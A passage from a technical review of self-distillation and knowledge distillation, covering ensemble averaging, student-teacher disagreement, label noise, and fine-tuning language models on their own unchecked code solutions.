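They also averaged independently trained models. As the number of models grew, the loss fell towards about 3.27, and the gap above that limit was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. By that rule, two models should reach about 3.49, close to the student's 3.44. On three question-answering benchmarks, average accuracy was 60.5% for the student, 60.4% for two averaged models and 58.5% for one model.

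This fits the multi-view account but doesn't show that the models learned different features, because averaging cancels random differences between training runs whatever their source. Kim and colleagues did find that ten networks trained jointly as one model had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single network's, so the benefit requires separate training and doesn't come from the extra weights.

The next-token labels in this experiment are noisy, and the models see them many times. Text from the teacher seems to work partly as a penalty, since the best weight decay was 0.1 for the student, compared with 1.6 for a model trained only on the original text. But the student also had a lower loss than that model's 3.57, so distillation achieved more than tuned weight decay alone. In linear regression, distillation cannot beat tuned weight decay on average for an isotropic signal.

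The comparison with linear self-distillation is loose, because the student was trained on new inputs as well as new labels. Training on the original text was also necessary, since a student trained only on the teacher's text had a loss of 4.07, much worse than its teacher's.

### Students that do not match their teachers

A linear student differs from its teacher only by a known amount of shrinkage, but deep students are less predictable. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that a deep student's predictions often differ greatly from its teacher's, even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. They investigated whether this happens because the optimiser fails to find the matching weights, so that student and teacher disagree even on the training inputs.

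In self-distillation, a student's failure to match its teacher can be useful. When Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the CIFAR-100 distillation set, students agreed more closely with their teachers but had lower test accuracy. For deep networks, no formula like the linear filter describes where a student will differ from its teacher, or whether those differences will correct the teacher's errors or add new ones.

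*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found no simple link between agreement and quality in language models. Students that agreed more with their teachers did worse on two sets of arithmetic problems. But the students were small models with larger teachers, so the result may not carry over to self-distillation.

### Teachers that have memorised the noise

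If a teacher fits every training label exactly, its predictions on the training inputs are the original labels, so a student trained on them learns from the same noise. This is the case λ = 0 in the averaging formula, where w = 1.

Labelling new inputs with such a teacher doesn't remove the noise either. *Knowledge Distillation* (Kaplun, Malach and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that repeat the errors in their training labels when they classify new data. If 20% of the cats in the training set are labelled "dog", the network labels up to 20% of new cats "dog". A student that closely imitates this one network learns the same mistakes.

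Several teachers can solve the problem if their mistakes are independent. With ten teachers that are each wrong on 20% of inputs, a majority vote (with ties broken at random) is wrong on only about 2%. Kaplun and colleagues trained ten 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with such errors, and averaging them removed almost all the noise. A single student trained on new images, each labelled by one of the ten teachers at random, gave a similar result. Neighbouring images then have different errors, which the student can average out. Teachers that copy the label of the nearest training example would all repeat the same errors if they shared a training set, so voting would not help.

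With one teacher and one training set, a penalty or early stopping has to reduce the noise before or during distillation. In the earlier cluster of 100 examples with 20 wrong labels, a teacher stopped at t/n = 1 has fitted the shared part of the labels but only 9.5% of the individual part. An unpenalised student trained to convergence on the teacher's predictions doesn't learn the wrong labels, but it only reproduces the teacher. If the student also stops at t/n = 1, only 0.9% of the individual part remains. Some of the differences between examples may be real, so stopping twice helps only if the teacher stopped too late.

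Classifiers trained with cross-entropy gradually lose their useful uncertainty. Adelöw and colleagues point out that, late in training on the original labels, the probabilities of all classes except the labelled one approach zero and differences between examples of the same class vanish. Mixing the original labels into every round of distillation keeps pushing the network to lose this uncertainty.

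Their method therefore gradually reduces the weight of the original label. For convolutional networks, the label initially counts as 1,000 observations. After each epoch, the method discounts all earlier observations, including the label, by 1% and adds the current prediction as one new observation. The original label's share of the total falls to about 85% after 100 epochs and 61% after 200. Adelöw and colleagues report that this reduces the rise in test error during training on noisy labels, and that adding a contrastive loss, which compares the representations of different images, gives the best robustness to label noise so far.

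### Fine-tuning on a model's own programs

Some recent methods called self-distillation have little to do with label noise. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each language model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. The share of problems in a coding benchmark that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

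The sampling settings can explain how unchecked solutions help. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Truncation removes the least likely tokens. At some points in a program only one token is correct, while at others several are good. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.99 and 1,000 wrong ones share the rest equally. If T = 1 and the training samples use only the ten most likely tokens, the student learns to choose a wrong one less than 0.01% of the time. A program with 100 such points then avoids every error 99% of the time, compared with 37% before. Where several tokens are good, truncation keeps them all, and sampling at a higher temperature can still explore them.

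Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by changing only the sampling temperature of the original model, but its score never exceeded 43.5%. They also generated training data at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish, yet fine-tuning on them raised the score to 48.1%. If such bad labels still help, removing errors from labels can't be the main mechanism.

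A student that matched those samples perfectly would behave like the original model at about twice the temperature used for testing. Unless the original model does well at temperatures that high, the student must have improved partly by failing to match its training data.

The correctness of samples matters more when a method selects which ones to train on. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains a model only on programs that pass an automatic check. The gain on new tasks rose roughly linearly as the share of correct programs among those admitted rose from 25% to 100%. Incorrect programs act like noisy labels, but the check removes them before training, whereas ordinary self-distillation averages over noisy labels. Running a program also provides information that the model's own predictions don't contain, and no linear student receives such information.

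In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model generates several solutions, checks them and trains on those that pass. This removes errors the model can recognise, but a mistake it makes both when solving a problem and when checking the answer stays in the training data.
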